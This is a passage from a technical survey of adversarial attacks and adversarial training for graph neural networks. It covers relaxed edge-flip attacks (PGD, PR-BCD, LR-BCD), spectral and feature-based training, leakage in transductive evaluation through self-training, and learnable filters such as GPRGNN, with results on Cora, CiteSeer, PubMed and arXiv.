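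The random version did better in 11 of 21 combinations of model and graph, and the generator in 10, so finding the worst case seems to contribute little to clean accuracy. Its effect on robustness is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues found that training with random noise helped against randomly added links, up to 30% of the edges, but an attacker chooses links more carefully. They present their results under Metattack and PGD only as charts.

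### Turning edge flips into numbers

An edge is either there or not, so there is no slightly altered edge for a gradient to point to. Xu and colleagues solved this by letting the attacker flip edges partially. Each pair of nodes gets a number $P_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and the altered adjacency matrix is

$$\tilde A=A+(1-2A)\odot P,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. If nodes $i$ and $j$ have no link, the new entry is $P_{ij}$. If they have one, it is $1-P_{ij}$. At $P_{ij}=1$ the edge flips completely, and at 0.3 the model treats a missing link as a link with weight 0.3. A GCN can compute with such weights, so the loss now has a gradient with respect to every $P_{ij}$.

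The attack then repeats two operations. The first is a gradient step upwards, which gives a matrix of scores:

$$S=P+\alpha\,\nabla_P\,\ell.$$

The second is a projection, which replaces $S$ with the closest matrix whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most the budget $\Delta$. The attack first clips every score to the range from 0 to 1. If the clipped scores sum to at most $\Delta$, the projection is complete. Otherwise, the attack subtracts the same amount from every unclipped score and clips the results, using bisection to find the amount that makes them sum to $\Delta$.

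After the last step, $P$ still contains fractions, so the attack flips each edge with the probability given by its entry in $P$. It draws several graphs this way, discards those over the budget and keeps the one with the highest loss.

Suppose that four nodes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ have the scores below after a gradient step, and that the global budget is 2.

| Pair | Score | After the projection |
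|---|---|---|
| $(a,b)$ | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| $(a,c)$ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| $(b,d)$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $(c,d)$ | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The scores add up to 2.8, so the projection subtracts 0.2 from each of the four to bring the total to 2. The most likely draw flips $(a,b)$ and $(a,c)$, the two pairs with the highest scores, with a probability of $0.7\times0.6\times0.6\times0.7$, or about 18%. About 30% of draws flip three or four pairs and exceed the budget, so the attack needs several draws.

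The problem with this method is its memory use, which grows with the square of the number of nodes because the method stores a number for every pair of nodes, linked or not. At four bytes each, the 3.7 million pairs in Cora take 15 megabytes. The arXiv graph has about 14 billion pairs, so $P$ alone takes more than 50 gigabytes. The gradient computation has to keep more arrays of the same size, because a graph with a fractional weight on every pair has no zeros to skip. Gosch and colleagues estimate that training this way on arXiv requires several terabytes.

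### Random blocks and a greedy projection

PR-BCD keeps the gradient steps and the projection but updates only a block of pairs at a time. It starts by drawing $b$ pairs at random and setting $P$ to zero everywhere else. At each step, it takes a gradient step on the pairs in the block and projects the result onto the budget. It then replaces the pairs whose value has dropped to zero, or at least the lower half of the block, with new random pairs. Harmful edges therefore stay in the block from step to step. Memory grows with $b$ instead of the square of the number of nodes.

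When Gosch and colleagues test their models, the block holds 500,000 pairs, or 3 million on arXiv. On Cora that is roughly a seventh of all pairs, so the attack can examine most of them in a few dozen steps. On arXiv, even if each of 20 training steps used an entirely new block of 3 million, the attack would cover only 60 million pairs, about 0.4% of the total. It can still do a lot of damage, presumably because there are so many harmful links that missing the worst one barely weakens it, but the model doesn't train against the worst graph in the set.

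PR-BCD's projection handles only a global budget. Adding local budgets would require projecting onto a set with a separate constraint for every node, which is known to be a hard problem. LR-BCD uses a greedy rule instead of finding the closest matrix that meets the budgets. It goes through the possible changes from highest to lowest score and accepts each one that fits within the global budget and the local budgets of both nodes. It subtracts each accepted change from all three budgets and skips the rest.

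With the same four scores, a global budget of 2 and a local budget of 1 for every node, the rule works as follows.

| Pair | Score | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,b)$ | 0.9 | accept | all budgets have room |
| $(a,c)$ | 0.8 | skip | $a$ has used its budget |
| $(b,d)$ | 0.6 | skip | $b$ has used its budget |
| $(c,d)$ | 0.5 | accept | $c$, $d$ and the global budget each have one change left |

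The attack flips $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, changing one edge at every node. With only the global budget, it would have flipped the top two pairs, which both include node $a$.

The greedy rule's running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the block, because the main work is sorting, but the rule doesn't always find the best choice. In the example, $(a,c)$ and $(b,d)$ together also score 1.4 and respect every budget. If the score of $(c,d)$ were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the rule would still accept $(a,b)$ first and finish with 1.3, although 1.4 was available. An attacker with a more thorough search could therefore find a more harmful graph in the same set that the model trained on.

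With LR-BCD, adversarial training on arXiv takes less than 20 gigabytes of memory and about ten seconds per epoch. The resulting models are also more robust. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, the model from their Karate Club example, with a global budget of 10% of the edges. An attacker then had to change twice as many edges as after ordinary training to push the model's accuracy below that of a network that ignores the links.

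### Rules in place of a search

Another way to save computing is to describe the graph by a few numbers that can change smoothly. One can write any symmetric matrix, including the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$ of the GCN, as a sum of simple patterns:

$$\hat A=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,u_i u_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each eigenvector $u_i$ assigns one number to every node, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the strength of that pattern. The strongest patterns tend to capture large groups of densely linked nodes. Methods that use eigenvalues and eigenvectors are called spectral.

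Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, keep only the $r$ strongest patterns, 30 for Cora and 150 for PubMed, and drop the rest. They then perturb what remains. With $U$ for the eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ for the eigenvalues, the perturbation of $U$ is

$$\delta_U=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_U\,\ell,$$

and $\delta_\Lambda$ follows the same formula. This is a single step in the direction that raises the loss most, with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus half of the loss with perturbed eigenvectors plus half of the loss with perturbed eigenvalues. For the 2,485 papers in the connected part of Cora, the attacker adjusts about 75,000 numbers instead of 3 million, and an update needs two extra forward passes and one extra backward pass.

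Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 test nodes on each graph, changing as many edges at each node as it originally had. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the attacked nodes of Cora.

| Model | Nettack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| GCN trained on graphs from PGD | 10.1 | 45.2 |
| GCN with the strongest 30 patterns only | 66.5 | 56.1 |
| Same, with spectral adversarial training | 69.5 | 69.6 |

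Training against PGD helped a lot against PGD but hardly at all against Nettack. Spectral training did well against both. Most of its gain comes from dropping the weak patterns, as the third row shows, including all but three points of the gain under Nettack. Earlier researchers had found that Nettack mostly disturbs those patterns, so removing them removes much of the attack. Adversarial training adds 13.5 points under PGD and brings clean accuracy back to about 85%, after dropping the weak patterns lowers it from 86.6% to 78.3%.

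There are two reasons to read the high figures with caution. Li and colleagues computed both attacks on an ordinary GCN and then applied the altered links to the defended model, so neither attack was adaptive, meaning optimised against the defence. An attacker who knows that the model ignores weak patterns can look for links that change the strong ones. The budget is also as large as the node's degree, so some of the accuracy under attack may be over-robustness.

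Liu and colleagues (2024) use the spectrum to guide the search instead of replacing the graph. The energy of a graph is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix. Their graph subspace energy counts only a selected part of the spectrum, and they treat it as an indicator of how well robustness to edge changes will generalize. During training, they steer the attack step toward altered graphs with high subspace energy and use fast approximations to avoid a full decomposition at every step.

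For feature attacks, there is a case in which no search is necessary at all. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, remove the nonlinear function from an $L$-layer GCN. A feature change $\Delta X$ then shifts the output by $\hat A^{L}\,\Delta X\,W$, where $W$ is the product of the weight matrices of all layers. They ask which $\Delta X$ makes this shift largest (in the spectral norm, the most that the shift matrix can stretch a vector) when the sum of the squared feature changes may not exceed $\gamma$. The answer is

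$$\Delta X^{\star}=\sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\|\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\|_2}\;w_1^{\mathsf T}.$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so $\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1$ lists the square root of each node's link count, including its link to itself. The vector $w_1$ has one entry per feature and is the direction that the weights $W$ amplify most. The formula has rank one, so every node's features move in the same direction and only the amount differs.

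The reason for the square roots is that they pass through message passing unchanged. Since each row of $\tilde A$ adds up to the node's link count,

$$\hat A\,\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\mathbf 1=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde D\,\mathbf 1=\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1.$$

In a connected graph, only one pattern of perturbation passes through every layer without shrinking, the one that divides the squared budget among nodes in proportion to their link counts. An attacker who wants the effect to survive all the layers therefore puts the whole budget on this pattern. For an account with three neighbours that have no other links, the link counts are 4, 2, 2 and 2, including each node's link to itself, so the account receives 40% of the squared budget and each neighbour 20%.

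Their training method, SepAT, computes $\Delta X^{\star}$ for the current weights at each update and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss and weight decay:

$$\frac{\alpha}{|V_L|}\sum_{u\in V_L}\ \sum_{s\in\{+1,-1\}}\big\|f_\theta(A,X+s\,\Delta X^{\star})_u-f_\theta(A,X)_u\big\|_2^2.$$

$V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes. The penalty is small when the output barely changes, even if the output is wrong, because only the ordinary loss measures correctness. The penalty covers both signs because ReLU responds differently to increases and decreases in its input. Making the weights smaller would not help, because it would shrink the model's margins on clean data by the same factor as the effect of the attack.

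The graph part of the formula stays the same throughout training, and a quick update at each step keeps $w_1$ current, so the attack adds almost no computation. Mafi and colleagues increase the size of the perturbation gradually over the first 50 epochs. Without this warm-up, training became erratic and both clean and robust accuracy fell, which gives some support to the shorter warm-up in the loop of Gosch and colleagues.

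The experiment used a two-layer GCN with a perturbation of size $\sqrt\gamma=10$. The worst-case column gives the lower of the accuracies under $+\Delta X^\star$ and $-\Delta X^\star$.

| Graph | Clean, ordinary | Clean, SepAT | Worst case, ordinary | Worst case, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% | 82.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| CiteSeer | 69.9% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

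On Cora, the method recovers 25 points of accuracy under attack and loses half a point of clean accuracy. On PubMed, it gains 2.0 points under attack and loses 2.2 without one. Mafi and colleagues attribute the weaker result on PubMed to the penalty acting only along the direction $w_1$, while most of the damage there comes from how the attack spreads over the nodes. That explanation is not entirely satisfying, because the perturbation used in training also includes the spread over the nodes.

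Cora's features also record only whether each word occurs in a paper. A perturbation of size 10 is equal in size to flipping 100 entries, but the formula spreads it as fractional changes across all the papers, which no real edit of the words could produce.

The larger problem is that the formula finds the worst case only for a GCN without the nonlinear function, which the real GCN has. In the same paper, a 40-step PGD search on the features lowered an ordinary GCN's accuracy by 64.1 points on PubMed and 76.2 points on Cora-ML, while the formula lowered it by 43.7 and 57.4 points. Mafi and colleagues tested SepAT only against the attack that its own penalty uses. They acknowledge that they did not test it against adaptive attacks that push in other directions, and their method doesn't deal with changed edges.

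## Keeping test nodes out of adversarial training

A GNN can score well under attack without having learned anything about attacks when its training graph already contains the test nodes and their true links. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers on adversarial training, published between 2019 and 2022, and found that all of them used this transductive setting. The eight include the PGD training of Xu and colleagues, GraphAT, and the spectral training of Li and colleagues.

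### A defence that stores the clean graph

Suppose the payment platform saves a copy of its graph on the day it trains the fraud detector. Later, the fraudster from the worked example adds the five links that would flip the label to honest. But the platform runs the detector on the saved copy, where the account still has only its three suspicious neighbours, so the label stays "fraudulent".

This defence withstands any number of edge changes, whichever algorithm picks them, and needs no adversarial training. But it also ignores every legitimate change made after the graph was copied, and it cannot classify accounts opened since then. A transductive test reveals neither weakness, because the copy includes all the test nodes and only the attacker changes the graph.

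Gosch and colleagues turn this into two propositions. Let $\ell_{0/1}$ be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With the test nodes numbered from $m+1$ to $n$, the number of errors without an attack and under the worst attack is

$$\mathcal L_{0/1}(f_\theta)=\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell_{0/1}\big(f_\theta(G)_i,y_i\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)=\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\ \sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell_{0/1}\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,y_i\big).$$

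Write $\tilde f_\theta$ for the GNN $f_\theta$ with the saved copy added, so that $\tilde f_\theta(\tilde G)=f_\theta(G)$ for every altered graph $\tilde G$.

The first proposition is that any GNN can become perfectly robust in this way at no cost in accuracy:

$$\mathcal L_{0/1}(f_\theta)=\mathcal L_{0/1}(\tilde f_\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_\theta).$$

The first equality holds because the two models make the same predictions on the clean graph. The second holds because $\tilde f_\theta$ makes those same predictions on every altered graph, so all the sums in the maximum are equal.

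The second proposition is that the copy also solves the min-max problem of adversarial training. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters with the fewest errors on the clean graph, and assume that the attacker may also leave the graph alone, so that $G$ is in $\mathcal B(G)$. Then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_{\theta^*})=\min_\theta \mathcal L_{0/1}(f_\theta)\le\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta).$$

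The equality is the first proposition applied to $\theta^*$. The inequality holds because the attacker may do nothing, so the strongest attack causes at least as many errors as no attack. Ordinary training plus a stored graph therefore does at least as well as the best possible adversarial training of the same GNN. Nobody can find $\theta^*$ exactly, since the test labels are unknown, but the result shows that remembering the graph is an advantage in this setting.

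### Why new nodes prevent this

In the inductive setting, the test nodes join the graph after training. Gosch and colleagues model this by drawing a larger graph $G'$ with labels $y'$ from a distribution $\mathcal D(G,y)$, which describes how the training graph might grow. With $\mathcal I$ for the set of new nodes, the error under attack becomes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)=\mathbb E_{(G',y')\sim\mathcal D(G,y)}\ \max_{\tilde G'\in\mathcal B(G')}\ \sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\ell_{0/1}\big(f_\theta(\tilde G')_i,y'_i\big).$$

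The expectation $\mathbb E$ averages over all the ways the graph could grow, and the copy of $G$ contains none of the new nodes. Saving more copies would not help, because different clean graphs can lead to the same attacked graph. For example, a new account with five ordinary neighbours may belong to an honest customer or to a fraudster who added the links.

A model can still become perfectly robust to edge changes by ignoring all links, but it then loses whatever accuracy the links provided. In the inductive setting, this loss lowers the measured clean accuracy, whereas the stored copy hides it.

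Part of the loophole remains because the test graph contains the training graph, so a model that memorized the training graph could still undo changes between two training nodes. Partly for this reason, Akhondzadeh and colleagues restrict their evolutionary attack to edges with at least one end among the attacked nodes. If a tenth of the nodes are test nodes, 81% of all pairs contain no test node, so an attack that spreads its changes evenly would waste most of its budget.

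### Leakage through self-training

The earlier GNNs had no stored copy, and none reached perfect robustness. But most of the papers used self-training, which gives a model something close to a copy. A first model trains on the clean graph and predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes, including the test nodes. A second model then trains on these pseudo-labels. On Cora, 140 nodes have real labels and more than 2,000 receive pseudo-labels.

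The first model used the test nodes' true links to predict their pseudo-labels, so the pseudo-labels reflect those links. The second model only has to learn which pseudo-label goes with which node's features. An attacker who changes links leaves the features alone, so what the model has learned still works under attack.

Gosch and colleagues measured the effect by training a GCN on transductive Cora with ordinary training, adversarial training, self-training, and a combination of adversarial training and self-training. The adversarial training used PGD with a budget of 10% of the edges. Most of the robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust than ordinary training. The pattern was the same for other architectures, on the citation network CiteSeer, and with a training budget of 5%.

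To show how far the leak can go, they then trained GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance, with pseudo-labels and a PGD budget of 100% of the edges. The table shows its accuracy in percent when the attacker also had a budget of 100% of the edges. FGSM is a simple attack that changes one edge at a time.

| Graph | No attack | PGD | PR-BCD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
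| Cora | 82.0 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| Cora-ML | 81.8 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| CiteSeer | 71.8 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 71.0 |

The model loses at most 1.4 points even when an attacker can make as many changes as there are links, which is enough to rewire most neighbourhoods completely. It has learned to behave like a network that uses only the features and was trained on labels that a first model inferred from the links.

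Such a result is especially misleading for anyone interested in unseen attacks. The model trained against PGD withstood PGD, PR-BCD and FGSM because it no longer used the edges, so the result does not show that robustness carries over to new search algorithms. On inductive Cora, GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD fell from 79.9% to 66.3% when PR-BCD changed 25% of the edges. The transductive model fell from 82.0% to 81.6% under the same attack and budget. The comparison is rough because the two had different training budgets (20% and 100%), but the gap is large.

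### The inductive procedure

Gosch and colleagues keep the test nodes out as follows. The counts are for Cora-ML, which has 2,810 papers in seven classes.

1. Draw 20 papers per class for training and 20 per class for validation, 140 each. Draw another 10% of all papers, 281, as test nodes, with the same mix of classes as the whole graph. The remaining 2,249 are unlabelled training nodes.
2. Remove the validation and test nodes from the graph, along with all their links.
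3. Train a first model on what is left, and use it to predict pseudo-labels for the 2,249 unlabelled nodes.
4. Train a second model adversarially on the same graph, with the real labels and the pseudo-labels.
5. Add the validation nodes and their links, attack them, and keep the weights with the lowest loss.
6. Add the test nodes and their links, attack them, and measure accuracy.

Self-training is legitimate here because the first model has no access to the test nodes or their links, so its pseudo-labels cannot contain information about them. The second model still gets about sixteen pseudo-labels for every real label, which helps it generalise.

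The attack budget in step 6 is a percentage of the test nodes' edges, counted as half the sum of the nodes' degrees. On Cora-ML, a 25% budget is about 200 edge changes for the 281 test nodes.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead sample 10% of the nodes each for training, validation and testing. They don't balance the classes, because in practice nobody can choose labelled nodes that way. The arXiv graph already has a split by date and labels for all its training nodes, so self-training offers no benefit there.

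### How much adversarial training adds

Even in the inductive setting, much of the robustness comes from self-training. The table shows accuracy in percent under LR-BCD with a 25% budget, from experiments by Gosch and colleagues. The last column gives results for self-training combined with adversarial training on LR-BCD.

| Graph | Model | Ordinary | Self-training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 47.9 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
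| Cora-ML | GCN | 48.5 | 55.8 | 59.4 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 45.3 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
| PubMed | GCN | 52.8 | 57.9 | 60.7 |
| Cora | GPRGNN | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Cora-ML | GPRGNN | 57.0 | 65.5 | 74.4 |
| CiteSeer | GPRGNN | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| PubMed | GPRGNN | 54.0 | 61.8 | 74.7 |

For the GCN, self-training adds 5.1 to 9.4 points over ordinary training, and adversarial training adds a further 1.0 to 3.6. Each figure is an average over three random splits, with standard errors of up to 3.4 points for the GCN, so the smallest gains may be noise. GPRGNN benefits more from adversarial training, by 2.4 points on Cora and 12.9 on PubMed.

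Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, also obtained similar results on inductive Cora. Under the same attack and budget, an ordinary GCN reached 51.2%, a self-trained GCN 60.7%, and a GCN with both self-training and adversarial training 62.8%. For GPRGNN the figures were 55.6%, 60.2% and 64.8%. Under PR-BCD with a 50% budget, the self-trained GCN did better than the adversarially trained ones, at 37.2% against 33.4% and 34.6%. Comparing adversarial training only with ordinary training therefore overstates its benefit, because a second ordinary training run would have produced some of the same gains with much less computation.

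These experiments all add adversarial training to self-training, so they don't show what adversarial training achieves alone. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, tested it without pseudo-labels on inductive CiteSeer. They trained GPRGNN and APPNP, which spreads each node's prediction over the graph with fixed weights. The table shows accuracy in percent without an attack and under an LR-BCD attack with a 25% budget.

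| Model | Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | Ordinary | 70.9 | 56.0 |
| APPNP | Adversarial, with LR-BCD | 72.0 | 57.8 |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial, with LR-BCD | 59.4 | 53.8 |

Adversarial training improves APPNP by 1.7 points, about as much as the spread between runs. Most of that gain is higher accuracy even without an attack, since the attack still lowers accuracy by 14.2 points, compared with 14.9 before. In the same paper's main CiteSeer table, where the adversarially trained models appear to have also used self-training, APPNP rises from 56.9% to 65.9%. If so, adversarial training on its own accounts for only about a fifth of the combined gain.

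GPRGNN gains 8.7 points, and the damage from the attack falls from 14.6 points to 5.6. That seems to be a real effect of adversarial training, but the starting model is poor. Its clean accuracy of 59.6% is far below the 74.2% that Gosch and colleagues report for ordinary GPRGNN on the same graph, and Liu and colleagues give 74.4% and 63.6% in other tables. Any change in training may help a badly fitted model more, so the 8.7-point gain is hard to generalise from.

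Liu and colleagues' subspace-energy method reached 65.2% with APPNP and 67.9% with GPRGNN, also without self-training. The small gain for APPNP may therefore reflect training on LR-BCD more than adversarial training in general. On the evidence so far, a GCN or APPNP gets most of its robustness from the extra labels, and adversarial training matters more for a model that can change how it uses the links.

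### Signs of leakage in published results

A paper may not say outright whether the test nodes were in the training graph. Several details can give it away.

| Detail in the paper | Why it is a warning |
|---|---|
| The usual Cora split, with no step that removes test nodes | The model trains on the test nodes' true links |
| Pseudo-labels for "all unlabelled nodes" | In a transductive split, these include the test nodes |
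| Accuracy that hardly falls as the budget rises to 50% or 100% | The model may have stopped using the links |
| No row for self-training without adversarial training | The gain may come from the pseudo-labels |
| A defence that repairs the graph, tested on the graph it learned from | It may restore the true links from memory |
| Many attacked edges between two training nodes | A model can undo these changes from memory even in an inductive test |

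An inductive model that ignores the links also has flat accuracy, so flat accuracy does not prove leakage. Such a model, however, is only about as accurate as a network that uses the features alone. If the paper reports that network's accuracy and the defended model stays well above it under very large attack budgets, leakage is the more likely explanation.

Recent work on attacks after training has largely moved to the inductive setting. Lee and Park's defence is a separate model that learns to restore an altered graph to its clean version. They leave the validation and test nodes out of training because the model could otherwise memorise the clean graph. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report their main results in the inductive setting and put the transductive results in an appendix.

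The transductive setting is still reasonable for poisoning, where the defender never has a clean copy of the data to memorize. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) uses this setting to test a defence that trains many classifiers on separate parts of the labels or edges. In a benchmark that covers both evasion and poisoning, such as Ngo and colleagues', the split matters most for the evasion results.

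Even under evasion, a transductive test can match a real situation if the graph never changes for legitimate reasons, as in a closed archive of papers and citations. But the archive's owner doesn't need a robust GNN, because comparing the current graph with a backup reveals every change. Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness to changes after training matters most where legitimate changes also occur, as when customers open accounts and make payments every day.

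## Choosing a model that can adapt to perturbed edges

Adversarial training adjusts a model's parameters, so it can only produce behaviour that some setting of those parameters allows. A GCN's parameters transform node features but don't affect how much each neighbour counts. That depends only on node degrees, so a message from node $j$ to node $i$ has the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde D_{ii}\tilde D_{jj}}$ whether the link is genuine or an attacker added it. Training on attacked graphs therefore can't teach a GCN to rely less on links in general, or less on suspicious ones, though some other models can learn this.

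### A learned weight for each distance

GPRGNN works in two steps. An ordinary neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), first turns each node's features into class scores without using any links. The model then mixes these scores over the graph:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat A^{k}H\Big),\qquad H=\mathrm{MLP}(X).$$

$\hat A$ is the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix, and each multiplication by it mixes a node's scores with its neighbours'. $\hat A^kH$ therefore combines scores from nodes up to $k$ steps away. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ weights this mixture, and softmax turns the weighted sum into class probabilities. Gosch and colleagues use $K=10$ and train the eleven coefficients together with the MLP.

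Several familiar models are the same formula with fixed coefficients:

| Model | $\gamma_0,\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$ |
|---|---|
| MLP, which ignores the edges | 1, 0, 0, … |
| One GCN layer, without the nonlinearity | 0, 1, 0, … |
| APPNP with its usual setting | 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, …, and 0.35 for $k=10$ |

ChebNetII also learns its coefficients, but it replaces the powers $\hat A^k$ with Chebyshev polynomials. These are $T_0=I$, $T_1=M$ and $T_k=2M\,T_{k-1}-T_{k-2}$ for $k \ge 2$, where $M$ is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-links. They can express the same kinds of mixture and avoid the large swings that high-degree polynomials often have near the ends of their range. Since $T_0=I$, setting every coefficient after the first to zero again gives a network that ignores the edges.

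The account with three suspicious neighbours shows what a learned weight can do. Let its score be $\gamma_0$ times its own feature plus $\gamma_1$ times the average feature of itself and its neighbours. The simplified GCN has $\gamma_0=0$ and $\gamma_1=1$. The last column describes a different account, a fraudster with an ordinary profile (feature $-1$) and three suspicious neighbours.

| $\gamma_0$ | $\gamma_1$ | Edge changes needed to flip the label | Feature changes needed | Label of the disguised fraudster |
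|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | fraudulent |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 6 | 2 | fraudulent |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no number is enough | 1 | honest |
| 1 | 0 | no number is enough | 1 | honest |

Putting a little weight on the account's own feature makes the model somewhat more robust to edge changes, and it still catches the disguised fraudster. With half the weight on that feature, no edge change can flip the label, but the model misses the fraudster. Robustness to feature changes falls with each row of the table. Adversarial training on edges doesn't account for this loss because its perturbation set includes no feature changes.

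### Results when the training and test attacks match

Flexibility alone does not make a model robust. *Convex–Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests models on PubMed against DICE, an attack that adds links between classes and removes links within them. With 20% of the edges changed, a GCN lost 23.8% of its accuracy, while two models with learned polynomial filters lost 7.9% and 7.7%. But DICE picks its links without using the model. In the inductive experiments of Gosch and colleagues on the same graph, PR-BCD with a 25% budget reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained GPRGNN from 78.8% to 42.7%, not much better than the GCN's 39.3%. With adversarial training, GPRGNN's accuracy under the attack was 68.8%.

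The next table gives their results for Cora-ML, also under PR-BCD with a 25% budget. Adversarial training also used PR-BCD, with a 20% budget, and was combined with self-training. Each test attack was optimised against the finished model.

| Model | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.0 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| APPNP | 42.3 | 45.7 | 46.6 |
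| ChebNetII | 44.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |
| GPRGNN | 46.6 | 54.9 | 69.0 |

Without an attack, the ordinary GCN and the adversarially trained GPRGNN both reach 82.5% accuracy. Adversarial training adds less than a point to self-training for the two models with fixed mixing, but 14 points for GPRGNN. ChebNetII gains only 5 points, although it can express similar filters, so a learnable filter is not sufficient by itself. ChebNetII did even worse on Cora, where one version lost 6.7 points of clean accuracy compared with the GCN, with a standard error of 9.6, which suggests that its training sometimes failed.

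On CiteSeer, Gosch and colleagues compare these models with Soft Median, a strong defence that needs no adversarial training. It replaces the plain average with one that gives less weight to neighbours whose representations lie far from the neighbourhood median. All the models in the table have a clean accuracy between 72% and 76%.

| Model | LR-BCD, 25% budget | PR-BCD, 25% budget |
|---|---|---|
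| GCN, ordinary training | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| Soft Median | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN, self-training only | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| ChebNetII, adversarial training with the same attack | 61.7 | 57.8 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training with the same attack | 70.1 | 64.3 |

Adversarially trained GPRGNN beats Soft Median by 8.6 and 11.7 points under the two attacks. The comparison isn't quite even because Soft Median had no pseudo-labels. GPRGNN with self-training alone already beats it, and adversarial training accounts for about 6.5 points of the lead under each attack.

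Two Wikipedia graphs, Squirrel and WikiCS, are a harder test. Linked pages in Squirrel often differ in class, and neighbourhoods in WikiCS, a network of computer-science articles, mix classes more than those in the citation graphs. The figures are accuracies at a 25% budget, with standard errors over three splits.

| Graph and attack | GCN, ordinary | GPRGNN, ordinary | GPRGNN, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
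| WikiCS, LR-BCD | 35.4 ± 2.6 | 49.7 ± 4.9 | 62.8 ± 2.1 |
| WikiCS, PR-BCD | 30.2 ± 2.5 | 50.0 ± 1.2 | 54.1 ± 0.8 |
| Squirrel, LR-BCD | 15.8 ± 1.4 | 28.4 ± 5.1 | 33.8 ± 3.7 |
| Squirrel, PR-BCD | 6.9 ± 0.6 | 15.3 ± 1.4 | 28.9 ± 9.1 |

The WikiCS gains are larger than the noise. On Squirrel, the gain under LR-BCD is smaller than the standard error of the difference, and the gain under PR-BCD is only about 1.5 times its standard error. No model does well on Squirrel, where even clean accuracies are about 40%.

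On arXiv, the largest graph, the advantage mostly disappears. GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD on a 5% budget did worse under PR-BCD than the ordinarily trained model, with 52.0% against 54.0% at a 5% budget and 44.4% against 50.3% at 10%. Training with LR-BCD helped against LR-BCD, but only by about one point at either budget. APPNP, with its fixed coefficients, gained 5.6 points at 10% and finished slightly ahead of GPRGNN. Gosch and colleagues attribute this to the graph's different structure, where changing even 1% or 2% of the edges does a lot of damage. The short training attack may also contribute, since it examines only a tiny share of the possible edges.

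### Low-pass and high-pass filters

The learned coefficients also show how GPRGNN becomes robust. Suppose two accounts are linked only to each other and have scores 3 and 1. Their scores are the sum of a shared part, $(2,2)$, and a difference, $(1,-1)$. Every entry of $\hat A$ is $\tfrac12$ here, so multiplying by $\hat A$ preserves the shared part and removes the difference.

- With $\gamma=(0,1)$, the output is $(2,2)$. This is a low-pass filter, which keeps what neighbours have in common.
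- With $\gamma=(1,-1)$, the output is $(1,-1)$. This is a high-pass filter, which keeps how a node differs from its neighbours.
- With $\gamma=(1,0)$, the output is $(3,1)$, the scores of the MLP.

The names come from sound, where a low-pass filter keeps slow vibrations and removes fast ones. On a graph, a "slow" pattern is one that changes little from a node to its neighbours. In a larger graph there are as many patterns as nodes, namely the eigenvectors of $\hat A$, and GPRGNN multiplies the pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by

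$$g(\lambda)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\lambda^k.$$

Eigenvalues near 1 correspond to patterns that vary slowly across the graph, and the lowest eigenvalues correspond to patterns that vary quickly. A low-pass filter keeps the slow patterns, so it suits homophilic graphs such as citation networks.

Ordinary training on CiteSeer produced a low-pass filter. Adversarial training with PR-BCD, which has only a global budget, produced a high-pass filter instead, and the same happened on Cora and Cora-ML. Adversarial training with LR-BCD, which adds local budgets, kept the filter mostly low-pass but let more of the higher frequencies through.

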